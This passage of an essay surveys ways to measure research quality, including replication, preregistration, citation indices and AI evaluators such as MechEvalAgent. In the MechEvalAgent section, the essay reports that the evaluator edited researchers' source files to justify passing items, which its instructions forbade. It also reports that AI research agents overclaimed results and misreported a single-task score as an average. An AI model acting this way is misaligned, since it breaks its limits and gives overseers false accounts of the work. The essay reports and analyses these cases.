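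Some defenders of replication had endorsed something close to that rule. Devezer and colleagues quote Wagenmakers and colleagues, who called findings that do not replicate "worse than fairy tales". They also quote a milder claim from the reform literature, that replication increases confidence in the truth of a finding. Both statements predate the criticism, but the milder one holds up fairly well against it. A successful replication should raise confidence whenever true results replicate more often than false ones, even if some false results replicate every time. Devezer and colleagues object that the milder claim doesn't always hold. They are right about fields whose errors are mostly built into their instruments, but the claim seems safe where the main danger is chance findings.

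### Robustness to analysis choices

Analysts have to make many small choices, such as which variables to control for and which outliers to drop. Hullman describes studies in which many teams were given the same data and question, such as whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and reached widely varying answers. To check robustness, an evaluator varies the choices and sees whether the result persists. In a multiverse analysis, it runs every reasonable combination. A stable result is evidence that the authors did not rely on one convenient choice.

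Several recent proposals go further and treat the share of analyses that agree as a measure of credibility. This can mislead, as in an invented study of whether coffee causes heart disease in a population where coffee drinkers also smoke more. The evaluator tries four versions of the analysis, which control for nothing, income, exercise or smoking, and combines each with two ways of coding age and two rules for outliers, making 16 analyses. Coffee appears harmful in the 12 that ignore smoking, and the effect vanishes in the four that control for it. The result therefore holds in 75 per cent of the multiverse, even though every analysis that accounts for smoking contradicts it.

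Hullman explains that the share of analyses that agree is not the probability that the claim is true, because the analyses are not a random sample from any population. Somebody chose which ones to include, and experts in the same field often disagree about that choice. If the evaluator had added three more ways of controlling for smoking, the share would have dropped to 12 out of 28 with the same data.

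AI worsens the problem by making extra analyses so easy to run. Hullman cites a model by Fishman and Sekeres in which the 50 or so checks in a typical economics paper no longer protect enough against false discoveries, because authors can now search through far more analyses for one they like. In the model, keeping the rate of false discoveries where it was would take about 7,000 checks, and a reviewer could hardly judge whether each one was reasonable.

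### Preregistration

A preregistration is a dated plan of the analysis that researchers file before they collect their data. The evaluator checks that the plan exists and that the paper follows it. Passing both checks is evidence that the researchers did not choose their analysis after seeing which one worked. That matters because 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, each with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, have a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one "significant" result.

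Human reviewers rarely compare a paper with its preregistration, but an AI evaluator could open the preregistration every time. In a study Hullman cites of 201 articles in PLOS journals, only 14 per cent had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration.

What a match is worth is harder to settle. Reformers often argue that looking at data before deciding how to test them makes the test invalid. Devezer and colleagues reply that statisticians do this safely all the time, provided that they allow for it. Suppose an analyst compares two groups that don't really differ, sees which average is higher, and only then runs a one-sided test in that direction. The usual cut-off for a 5 per cent error rate is z = 1.645. But the analyst has already ruled out negative values of z, so the real error rate is

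P(Z > 1.645 | Z > 0) = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10

With a cut-off of 1.96, the false-positive rate is 0.025 / 0.5, or 5 per cent again. The test is valid even though the analyst took the hypothesis from the data.

Preregistration doesn't guarantee validity either. A team can register a test that assumes normally distributed data, find that the data aren't normal, and follow the plan to an invalid conclusion. The evaluator would record a perfect match with the plan. It would give no credit to a careful exploratory study with no hypothesis to register. Deviations are hard to interpret too, since a team may depart from its plan to fix a mistake or to rescue a result. According to Devezer and colleagues, a study of 16 preregistered papers in *Psychological Science* found that researchers often departed from their plans.

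Nosek and colleagues claim that even a preregistration with reported deviations gives readers "substantially greater confidence" than none. Devezer and colleagues quote this claim and answer that statistical theory does not support it. They are right about the validity of a known procedure, but readers can only allow for choices they know about, and few papers list every analysis their authors tried. A dated plan is at least some evidence of which procedure the authors used. Hullman, who opposes making preregistration mandatory, also accepts that preregistration helps readers tell predictions from explanations made afterwards.

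### Tracing claims to evidence

To check traceability, an evaluator looks for the table, analysis or program output that supports each conclusion. Finding that support is evidence that the authors haven't invented a result or claimed more than they found. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, give an example from MechEvalAgent, an evaluator they built. An AI research agent had tried to find the parts of a language model that perform a grammatical task, and reported that its results strongly supported its hypothesis. MechEvalAgent checked the recorded output and found that those parts alone achieved −4.2 per cent of the original performance.

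Another project in the same study shows how the check can mislead, because a number can appear in the results and still be the wrong one for the claim. The research agent reported a score of +0.13 for a neuron it had identified as important. That score was in its results, but it came from a single translation task, and the agent presented it as the average over the full set. A human judge noticed this, but MechEvalAgent did not.

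For this reason, some designers check papers claim by claim. *FactReview* (2026) describes a system that runs a paper's code and determines how the output supports or challenges each claim, instead of only reporting whether the code ran. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that the conference execute the code and generate from it the document that reviewers read. Authors could improve the code, revise their list of claims or send a rebuttal, but could not rewrite the document to hide a limitation.

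### Integrity filters and epistemic filters

Hullman surveyed 40 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation, and kept the 23 that explicitly connected a machine-detectable signal with a dimension of research quality. These papers proposed all five of the indicators above, along with others such as statistical significance, novelty and coverage of related literature. She objects that designers often show that a machine can detect a signal, then write as though they had shown that the signal identifies good science.

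Hullman divides the uses of such signals into two kinds. **Integrity filtering** looks for basic signs that a paper is what it claims to be, such as references that exist, text that isn't plagiarised, and code that produces the reported numbers. These signs are necessary but not sufficient for a good paper. **Epistemic filtering** uses signals to judge how credible or valuable the research is, for instance by ranking papers on whether their results survive a multiverse analysis or whether their authors preregistered. She thinks current AI systems are well suited to integrity filtering, but she objects to epistemic filtering when designers don't state the assumptions that would make a signal informative.

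If the single-run paper's code gave a gain of one point instead of the reported two, an integrity filter would be right to stop the paper until its authors explained the difference. An epistemic filter might rank the same paper below a preregistered one, on the assumption that preregistered machine-learning papers are more often correct, which may be true but would need evidence.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) draws a similar line. It examines 117 papers by AI agents and concentrates on integrity, because a reported number either matches the results file or doesn't, while it treats novelty as inherently subjective. In practice the line is less sharp. A medical team may be unable to share patient records, so an honest paper can fail a supposedly necessary check. And although a program can match a number to a file, somebody has to judge whether the number supports the claim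 made from it.

### What a signal is worth

Hullman suggests asking how much a signal would improve a particular decision about a particular target. She imagines a reviewer who can either flag a study as fragile or leave it alone, and who scores 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Let θ be the fact the reviewer wants to know, S the signal, a the action and u(a, θ) the score. Without the signal, the reviewer has to pick one action for all studies, and the best expected score is

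V₀ = maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

With the signal, the reviewer can pick the best action for each value of S:

V_S = E_S[ maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | S] ]

The value of the signal is V_S − V₀. It is never negative, because the reviewer can always ignore the signal, and it is zero if the signal could never change the decision.

Hullman took her probabilities from a model that van Zwet and colleagues had fitted to 100 psychology replication studies. The signal was whether an exact replication gave a statistically significant result in the same direction. One target was whether the true effect in the original study was at least 2.8 times the standard error, which gives a study an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. The other was whether the study had the direction of the effect right, for example whether a treatment that seemed to help did help.

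The table applies her model to 1,000 studies. The right-hand column comes from her figures. The split between successful and failed replications is invented but chosen to reproduce her results.

| | Replication succeeds | Replication fails | All studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong signal | 190 | 16 | 206 |
| Weak signal | 122 | 672 | 794 |
| Right direction | 308 | 475 | 783 |
| Wrong direction | 4 | 213 | 217 |

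The first factor is signal strength. Without replications, the reviewer should flag all 1,000 studies, and will be right 794 times. With them, the reviewer flags only the 688 studies that failed to replicate, and is right 190 + 672 = 862 times. Replications therefore raise accuracy by 0.862 − 0.794 = 0.068, or about seven more correct decisions per hundred studies.

When judging direction without the replication results, the reviewer should leave every study alone, and will be right 783 times. Nearly all the studies that replicated have the right direction, but so do 475 of the 688 that failed, so a reviewer who knows the results should still leave every study alone. That reviewer is also right 308 + 475 = 783 times, so the replication results don't improve judgments of direction.

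The replication does give information about direction, as the milder defenders of replication would expect. In the invented split, success raises the probability that the direction is right from 78 to 99 per cent, and failure lowers it to 69 per cent. But neither result would change the reviewer's decision, because the reviewer would start to flag only below 50 per cent.

That threshold depends on treating both mistakes as equally bad. If missing a wrong direction is three times as bad as flagging a study needlessly, the reviewer should flag any study with more than a 25 per cent chance of a wrong direction. After a failed replication that chance is 31 per cent (213/688), so the reviewer now flags those studies. If a needless flag counts as one unit, the total penalty per 1,000 studies falls from 651 (3 × 217) to 487 (3 × 4 + 475). Hullman's zero therefore holds for her target, her set of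 studies and her scoring rule, and a journal with other priorities could get a different answer from the same replications.

The value of a check also depends on which other checks the evaluator has run. In Hullman's model, knowing whether the original result was statistically significant was worth 0.049 for judging signal strength. Knowing the replication result as well brought the total to 0.131, more than the sum of their separate values, 0.117.

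### Twenty-five scales for the same trials

Medical researchers tried to combine checks like these into a single quality score long before AI evaluators existed. In 1999, Peter Jüni and colleagues published a test of such scores in the medical journal *JAMA*. They took 17 clinical trials that compared low-molecular-weight heparin, a newer blood thinner, with standard heparin for preventing blood clots after surgery. With each of 25 existing quality scales, they sorted the trials into high and low quality and pooled the results of each group.

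With six of the scales, the newer drug showed a significant benefit in the low-quality trials but not in the high-quality ones. A doctor who trusted the better trials would have concluded that the benefit came from poor research. Seven scales gave the opposite pattern, and with the other 12, the two groups of trials gave similar results. Depending on the scale, the estimated risk of a clot on the newer drug in the high-quality trials ranged from 0.63 times the risk on the standard drug (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 0.90), a clear benefit, to 0.90 times (0.67 to 1.21), which is compatible with no benefit.

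One reason is that the scales did not all measure the same thing. *Quality of studies included* notes that many scales give points for features unrelated to whether a result is valid. For example, a trial can earn points for a power calculation and a clear account of who could take part, yet still be biased. The calculation affects how precise the trial is, and the account helps readers decide which patients the result applies to.

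Jüni and colleagues also tested whether the total scores, or three separate features of the trials, were associated with the size of the drug's apparent benefit. They found an association only for blinding of the people who assessed the outcomes. Trials in which the assessors knew who had received which drug exaggerated the benefit by 35 per cent on average (confidence interval 1 to 57 per cent). There was no such association for the total scores, concealment of the treatment allocation (whether staff could foresee which drug the next patient would get) or the handling of patients who withdrew.

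The paper recommended that reviewers assess the relevant features individually. Its evidence against total scores is stronger than its evidence for any one feature, since the result for blinding was only just significant and came from 17 trials. A later analysis of 276 trials, also mentioned in *Quality of studies included*, found that neither double blinding nor concealed allocation was associated with effect size.

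Cochrane, the international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, warned in its first formal guidance, in 1994, that complex scoring systems had not proved more reliable and could confuse the quality of a report with the quality of the trial (Pacheco and Riera, 2025, *Risk of Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*). Many of its review groups used numerical scores anyway. *Evaluation of the Cochrane Collaboration's tool for assessing the risk of bias* reports that research had shown such scores to be inadequate by 2005, when Cochrane's methods groups began work on a replacement.

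Cochrane's new tool, released in 2008, changed the question from how good a trial was to how likely its result was to be biased. Reviewers rated the risk of bias as low, high or unclear separately for randomisation, concealment, blinding, missing data, selective reporting and other sources of bias. For each rating, they described what the trialists had done, with quotations where possible. The developers published the tool in a journal in 2011, and the first of their seven principles was "Do not use quality scales". *A critique of narrative reviews of the evidence-base for ECT in depression* recalls this principle in discussing a later review of electroconvulsive therapy, which still used a scale of its own and gave an item on measuring suicide the same weight as randomisation.

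The change made it possible to see why a reviewer distrusted a trial, but it did not make reviewers agree. Pacheco and Riera cite studies that found poor agreement between reviewers with both the original tool and the revised version that Cochrane introduced in 2019. They recall a workshop on the revised tool where, after two hours of discussion, the audience could not agree on how to judge the first of its five domains. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* found that all 100 Cochrane reviews sampled from 2014 used the original tool, but many used it in ways Cochrane did not recommend.

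### An evaluator that runs the code

MechEvalAgent, which caught the −4.2 per cent result, also gives separate verdicts with reasons instead of a total score. Bai and colleagues built it on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and tested it on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. It receives the research plan, code, data, a walkthrough of the code and the final report. Several agents then work through checklists of yes-or-no items.

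One agent checks whether the conclusions match the recorded results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the report gives any measure of uncertainty. Another runs the code and checks that it calculates what the authors describe. A third repeats the experiment without access to the report, so it can't copy the expected answer. A separate agent then compares the two sets of results, with a tolerance of 5 per cent. Finally, an agent tests whether the finding holds on a new model or new data. It has up to three attempts to find a suitable case and needs only one success, so a pass is weak evidence that the finding is general.

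Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 research projects. AI agents had carried out 20 of them, half repeating known studies and half exploring open questions, and human researchers had published the other ten. Three human experts used the same checklists and ran the code themselves. They averaged 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes for the agents' projects and about an hour for the human ones.

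MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80 per cent of items. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, or 77 per cent, and reported 51 that they had not. One of these was in a project where the experts had found nothing wrong. The research agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples, and a repeat on the full data gave 0.72. The better figure doesn't excuse the omission, which a reader of the report could not have discovered.

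Some of the 51 may not be faults. Some reflect different readings of the checklist, especially an item on redundant code, where the system and the experts agreed only 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The scoring rule was also strict, since an item failed if it failed in any of three runs. When Bai and colleagues used a majority vote instead, agreement rose to 89.4 per cent. The experts rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but all three had co-written the study. Only one of them judged each project, and nobody measured how often two experts would have agreed. Tests with planted errors avoid part of this problem, because the testers know in advance which faults are there.

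Bai and colleagues tested two restricted versions to find out how much running the code contributed. One read only the report, and the other could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the experts dropped to about 45 per cent on average, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The restricted versions marked far too many items as failed, apparently because they had no evidence that the code worked. This is good evidence that an evaluator can't judge from text alone whether code runs or results repeat. It is much weaker evidence against text-only review in general, because many of the items were about execution.

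By contrast, the full system tended to look for reasons to pass an item when the checklist was ambiguous. In early runs it sometimes edited the researchers' source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The developers then strictly limited its file access and added a version-control system that records every change. The reviewing agents in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* had read-only access for the same reason.

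## Turning importance and originality into measures

An evaluator can run most checks of rigour on the day a paper arrives, but importance depends partly on later events. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that chemically modified RNA provokes a much weaker immune reaction than ordinary RNA. The paper attracted little attention for years. It became far more important when two of the main COVID-19 vaccines used modified RNA, and in 2023 Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize.

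Importance also depends on the time horizon and the audience. A record score on a popular benchmark may matter for six months and be forgotten within three years. A flood model of one valley may matter more to the engineers who run the valley's dam than to other hydrologists. If an evaluator's designers ask it to score "importance" without naming a horizon and an audience, nobody can tell which ones a score is based on.

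### Past, future and deserved influence

A single score for "significance" can measure whether work has had influence, will have it, or deserves it. Suppose the single-run paper gets 300 citations in two years because its method is easy to try. Then another team repeats the training with new seeds and finds a gain of only 0.4 points, and people stop using the method. The paper has had a lot of influence, will probably have little more, and arguably never deserved much.

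| Question | Kind of claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Has it had influence? | A fact about the past | Citations, and use in products, clinics or policy |
| Will it have influence? | A forecast | The same records, once the time horizon has passed |
| Does it deserve influence? | A judgement of value | Argument about whether the result is true, new and worth knowing |

A new submission has had no influence yet, so its score has to be either a forecast of its influence or a judgement of its value. Official criteria often don't specify which, as with the REF's "actual or potential influence".

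Whether an evaluator forecasts citations or judges what a paper deserves determines what information it should use. Famous authors tend to get more citations, so a forecaster has good reason to look at their names, but a judge of what the paper deserves should ignore them. *LLM4Impact* (2026) describes an open forecaster that predicts a paper's citation counts at several future dates from a prompt containing its abstract, authors, institution, venue, references and citation graph. Its error on log-transformed counts grew from 0.68 for the first year to 0.92 for the fifth. Using details such as the authors' institution is reasonable in a forecast, but a quality score that used them could change for the same paper if the authors moved to another university.

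### What citations measure

*Citation Statistics, Scientometrics* sets out the usual case for counting citations. Important findings lead to new research that cites them, so a high count is a sign of importance. The chapter calls this a simplified view and points out that somebody still has to decide what counts as a citation and where to count. Citations also have different purposes, but a plain count gives the same weight to a paper that builds on a method and one that reports failing to reproduce a result. The Web of Science database now sorts some citations into background, basis, support, differ and discuss, according to Maastricht University Library's *Citations and citation databases*.

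Fields differ greatly in how much they cite, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. Field normalisation adjusts for both:

normalised score = c / e

Here c is the paper's citation count and e is the average count for papers of the same field, year and type. A mathematics paper with 6 citations in a field that averages 3 scores 2.0. A cell biology paper with 30 citations in a field that averages 40 scores 0.75, although it has five times as many citations.

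The average is a poor guide to a typical paper, because a few papers receive most of the citations. If nine papers have 2 citations each and a tenth has 182, the average is 20, and nine of the ten papers score 0.1. Many analysts therefore prefer percentiles, and check, for example, whether a paper is in the most-cited tenth of its field. Both methods require someone to assign the paper to a field. With 10 citations, the paper on the bridge sensor would score 2.0 in civil engineering, where the average is 5, but 0.67 in electronics, where the average is 15.

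Normalising citation counts makes them comparable without changing what they measure. In *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019) divided quality into soundness, originality, scientific value and societal value. They concluded that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, and that there is no evidence that citations reflect the other dimensions. They also warned that funders who rely more on citations may pay less attention to soundness, originality and benefit to society.

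A paper's citation count may not reflect its soundness, originality or usefulness. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism has more than a thousand citations, mostly from authors who reject it. Review articles are often among the most cited papers in a field, though they report no new findings. Engineers who install the bridge sensor may never write a paper, so their use of it wouldn't show up in citation counts. Sound papers may still get more citations than unsound ones on average, but a designer can't assume that they do.

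### The disruption index

Citation counts cannot distinguish a paper that replaced earlier work from one that added to it. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed an index in 2017 that tries to do so by looking at what else the citing authors cite. If they cite the new paper and ignore the work it was based on, the index treats the new paper as disruptive. If they cite both, it treats the paper as consolidating. The formula is

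D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper. The index runs from −1 (fully consolidating) to 1 (fully disruptive).

Suppose a focal paper has two references, and eight later papers cite some part of this small network.

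| Later papers | Cite the focal paper? | Cite either of its references? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | No |
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes |

The index is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1 + 3) = 0.375, so the paper counts as moderately disruptive. If the first four citing papers had each included a courtesy citation to one of the older papers, F would be 0, B would be 5, and the index would drop to −0.625, even though the research in those four papers might have been the same.

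The index became widely known in 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become steadily less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) attributed the decline to faulty records. Many database entries, especially older ones, listed no references, although most of the original documents had some. In the example above, losing the two references would leave only the five papers that cite the focal paper, and the index would be 5 / 5 = 1, its maximum. As databases improved, such entries became rarer, so average disruptiveness would have fallen even if science had stayed the same. A plotting mistake had hidden these entries in the 2023 paper's graphs.

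Park and his co-authors replied that a substantial decline remains after they remove the entries without references. The trend is still disputed, but the fault in the index is clear from its formula. An evaluator has to check for missing references before calculating the index.

Researchers also disagree about what the index means when the data are good. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, argue that it captures relative innovation, meaning how far a paper has displaced its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. This explains why a paper can look far less disruptive only because it cites something famous. If one of the two references in the example were a classic that 1,000 other papers cited, R would be about 1,000 and the index would be about 0.003.

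*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) goes further. It criticises a study in which Cui and colleagues used the index to detect Kuhn's paradigm shifts, and questions why citing a paper without its references should be evidence that the paper is more original. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) makes a milder version of the same point. The index uses links between documents as a proxy for links between ideas, so it becomes noisier as more citations are made for reasons unrelated to ideas.

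The milder criticism seems right, since authors do sometimes stop citing old work because something better has replaced it. Several variants of the index are meant to reduce the noise. One, DI5, counts a later paper towards B only if it cites at least five of the focal paper's references. Leibel and Bornmann (2023) found in their review, *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, that DI5 agreed better than the original with other measures of the same idea, but they wanted more research on validity before anyone used such indices to evaluate research. These indices are of little use for a new submission, because F and B are both zero until somebody cites it.

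### Measuring novelty from references and text

Other measures require only the paper and earlier literature, so an evaluator can calculate them as soon as the paper appears. Brian Uzzi and colleagues published the best-known one in *Science* in 2013. They treated a paper as a combination of earlier knowledge and looked for unusual pairs of journals in its reference list.

They began by counting how often each pair of journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number of references in each paper and the number of citations each paper received, to find out how often the pair would appear together by chance. For each pair,

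z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

If two journals appear together 40 times when chance would give 100, with a standard deviation of 20, z is −3 and the combination is atypical. A pair that appears together 500 times against an expected 300, with a standard deviation of 25, has a z of 8 and is conventional.

A paper with 30 references has hundreds of pairs, so Uzzi and colleagues summarised them with two numbers. The median z-score shows how conventional the paper is overall, and the tenth percentile shows how unusual its strangest pairs are. Papers that were conventional overall but had some unusual pairs did best, with about 9 in 100 among the most-cited 5 per cent of papers, nearly twice the normal rate.

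This finding concerns influence, so it doesn't show that the measure captures originality. A mathematician who proves an old conjecture with a new argument may cite only the standard journals and look conventional. An author who knows about the measure can make a paper look more original by citing a journal from an unrelated field.

Text-based measures compare what papers say. A language model can convert each title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. A simple measure is then the distance from a paper to its closest predecessor:

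novelty(p) = 1 − max cos(v_p, v_q)

Here v_p is the paper's embedding, v_q is the embedding of an earlier paper q, and the maximum is over all earlier papers. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If the closest earlier paper has a cosine of 0.9, the novelty is 0.1.

Papers on similar subjects can contain very different ideas. A paper that refutes a famous result would look unoriginal because it shares most of its vocabulary with the original. A muddled paper that applies knot theory to dairy farming would score very well. The designers could instead ask a language model to judge novelty directly, but there is reason for caution. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which model-written reviews concentrated on technical validity and gave less attention to novelty than expert reviews did.

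### Models that predict reception

Researchers have recently trained language models to predict how a field will receive a paper. *ForeCite* (2025) describes a model that predicts average monthly citations from a paper's text alone. After the model was trained on 16 per cent of a corpus of 900,000 articles, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.826 with the actual rates. The model relied heavily on titles and abstracts, although it had more of the text. Much of a high correlation across a mixed collection of papers may also come from differences in topic popularity.

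Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, controlled for topic and age by comparing papers in pairs. From 2.1 million papers they made 720,341 pairs, each from the same subfield and period. One paper in each pair had at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30 per cent of the higher count. Their model, Scientific Judge, was given the titles and abstracts of both papers and predicted which had more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

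In the tests, the model saw each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and had to be right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25 per cent. The table gives results for their largest Qwen3 model, which has 30 billion parameters.

| What decided the better paper | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
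| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (Altmetric score) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

On the first test, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the best of the general models they tried, scored 81.6 per cent without special training. The training therefore brought a small open model to about the level of a much stronger one.

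The models may have memorised the answers. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model asked to produce citations reproduced highly cited papers much more accurately than obscure ones, so familiarity alone could reveal which paper was famous. Memorisation probably helps on the older papers, but Tong and colleagues also tested 194 pairs published after the release of the Qwen3 models, and training still raised accuracy from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent. Training also raised accuracy on pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist, so the model had not merely learned to recognise prestigious authors or institutions.

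The pairs were fairly easy to judge, however. In the main test, the winner had at least twice as many citations as the loser and at least 32 more. The ICLR pairs came from the top and bottom tenths of submissions, with a median difference of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Editors and funders more often have to choose between papers that are much closer together.

The time horizon was also short. Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected citations summed over all future years, but for the 2025 papers they used counts from July 2026, when the papers were about seven to nineteen months old. In one example, the model preferred a paper on an optimisation algorithm partly on the grounds that methods for generating training data go out of fashion faster. This reasoning is sensible for predicting next year's research but is unrelated to whether either paper is right.

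Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, built citations into the rating itself. They first trained a model on conference reviews, then rewarded it for ratings that matched later citations. A paper with c citations has a target rating of min(10, c/5), and a rating of r earns

10 − 1.8 × |r − target|

with a bonus of 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7. A paper with 20 citations has a target of 4. If the model gives it a 7 for an elegant proof, the reward is 4.6 instead of 10, so the training teaches the model to think less of the proof.

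On the 1,000 most-cited papers that conferences had rejected and other venues later published, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, against 0.492 for the human reviewers. This result calls for caution because Rasool and colleagues selected the papers by citation count, the outcome they wanted to predict, and an editor can't select submissions that way. The human ratings also averaged 5.32 for the most-cited tenth of these papers and 5.06 for the least-cited tenth, a small difference that is hard to reconcile with a correlation as high as 0.492.

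They also report that the model rated 10.2 per cent of high-impact rejected papers at least 7, compared with 1.8 per cent for human reviewers. But the model's ratings were almost a point higher on average, so it could have reached 7 more often without being better at identifying these papers.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to using citations as a training signal because citations take years to accumulate, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and are unavailable when an editor has to decide. They instead used the journal that published each paper as the signal. In each of eight social sciences, they sorted journals into four tiers, reduced each article to a short pitch with its research question and theory, and trained models to predict the tier from the pitch. Random guessing would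 be right 25 per cent of the time.

Scores for the best model in each field ranged from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. In management, the best trained model reached 59.2 per cent. Eleven leading general models averaged 31.1 per cent. The majority vote of a panel of 48 journal editors and board members was right 41.6 per cent of the time, excluding ties.

The trained models clearly learned something that general models lacked. It is less clear that they judge better than editors, because they were trained on 4,479 labelled examples, while the editors had to judge without the methods and results they would normally read. Journal tiers are also not independent of citations, because Gong and colleagues checked them against citation metrics in seven of the eight fields. They describe a tier as an institutional proxy, not the true quality of the work.

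### What reception leaves out

Tong and colleagues defend citations as a community verdict. They draw on the philosopher David Hume, who thought a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Hume's judges were experienced critics who had compared many works and put aside their prejudices. But people can cite a paper without having judged it, since they may want a dataset, a definition or a convenient example of a mistake.

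A model trained on how papers were received also can't learn which papers deserved a better reception. If nobody noticed a paper with an important negative result, the training data will label it as the worse paper. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only after a long delay, and that their controls can't remove every bias in citations.

Reception may also become a poorer guide as more authors write with AI. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave language models real papers with the authors and journals hidden and let them cite only a few. Models from different companies shared the same preferences, which the study did not detect in experts who chose from the same papers. The study covered only one topic and did not check whether the models' citations reached published papers. If authors keep the citations that models suggest, future citations will partly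 reflect the models' preferences, and a model trained on them could predict citations better while learning less about what researchers value.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) uses later publications to score research ideas that had not been carried out. An AI system proposed ideas using only the literature up to a certain date, and Jiang compared them with papers from the next 30 months. An idea scored well if it matched papers that gained citations or acceptance at good venues. These scores correlated negatively (−0.29) with language models' novelty ratings, and Jiang concludes that the models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

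That may be so, but the method is itself biased against unusual ideas. An idea can score only if somebody else publishes something similar within 30 months, so an idea nobody else would think of scores zero. A negative correlation with novelty is roughly what one would expect even if the novelty ratings were accurate. Somebody has to try an unusual idea to find out whether it is any good.

### Testing ideas by carrying them out

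Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas from an earlier study, in which expert reviewers had rated proposals by human researchers and by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ideas all concerned ways of prompting language models, on topics such as coding, safety and factual accuracy. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received a random idea from them, without knowing whether a person or the AI had written it. Of the 43 ideas, 19 came from human researchers and 24 from the AI.

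The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from either, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. The table gives the average ratings on a ten-point scale.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
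|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas on all four ratings and finished behind them. Their overall rating fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas. The difference between the two falls was statistically significant for every rating.

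The final lead of the human ideas is less certain. It is statistically significant for excitement, effectiveness and overall rating if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but reviews of the same project are not really independent. When the scores are averaged for each idea, none of the final differences is significant. The study is therefore good evidence that the reviewers had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

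This is partly because reviewers of a proposal had to assume the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After execution, reviewers could see the results, and they also noticed missing baselines, poor metrics and heavy computing requirements. Some AI proposals had also included plans that were impractical to carry out. One called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate the outputs, which impressed the first reviewers, but the researcher who executed it used a language model instead to save time and money. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas, and excluding those ideas did not change the conclusions.

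The fall in novelty scores is the most relevant result for anyone who scores originality from a proposal. Effectiveness scores ought to change once there are results, but novelty scores should have stayed about the same because the method didn't change. A likely main reason for the fall is that the first reviewers' novelty ratings partly reflected how ambitious and promising the AI proposals sounded. Some ideas may also have lost their novelty in the meantime, since the second group of reviewers could count anything published before December 2024 as earlier work, but this can't be the main reason because the novelty scores of the human ideas hardly changed.

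The early ratings also did not predict well which ideas would succeed. For the AI ideas, the rank correlation between ratings before and after execution was 0.08 for novelty and −0.39 for excitement. For the human ideas, the figures were −0.15 and 0.18. With only 24 AI ideas, a correlation of 0.08 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. Noisy ratings would also weaken the correlation. The study was limited to prompting methods that one person could test within three months, and a proposal for a clinical trial or a telescope may be easier or harder to judge.

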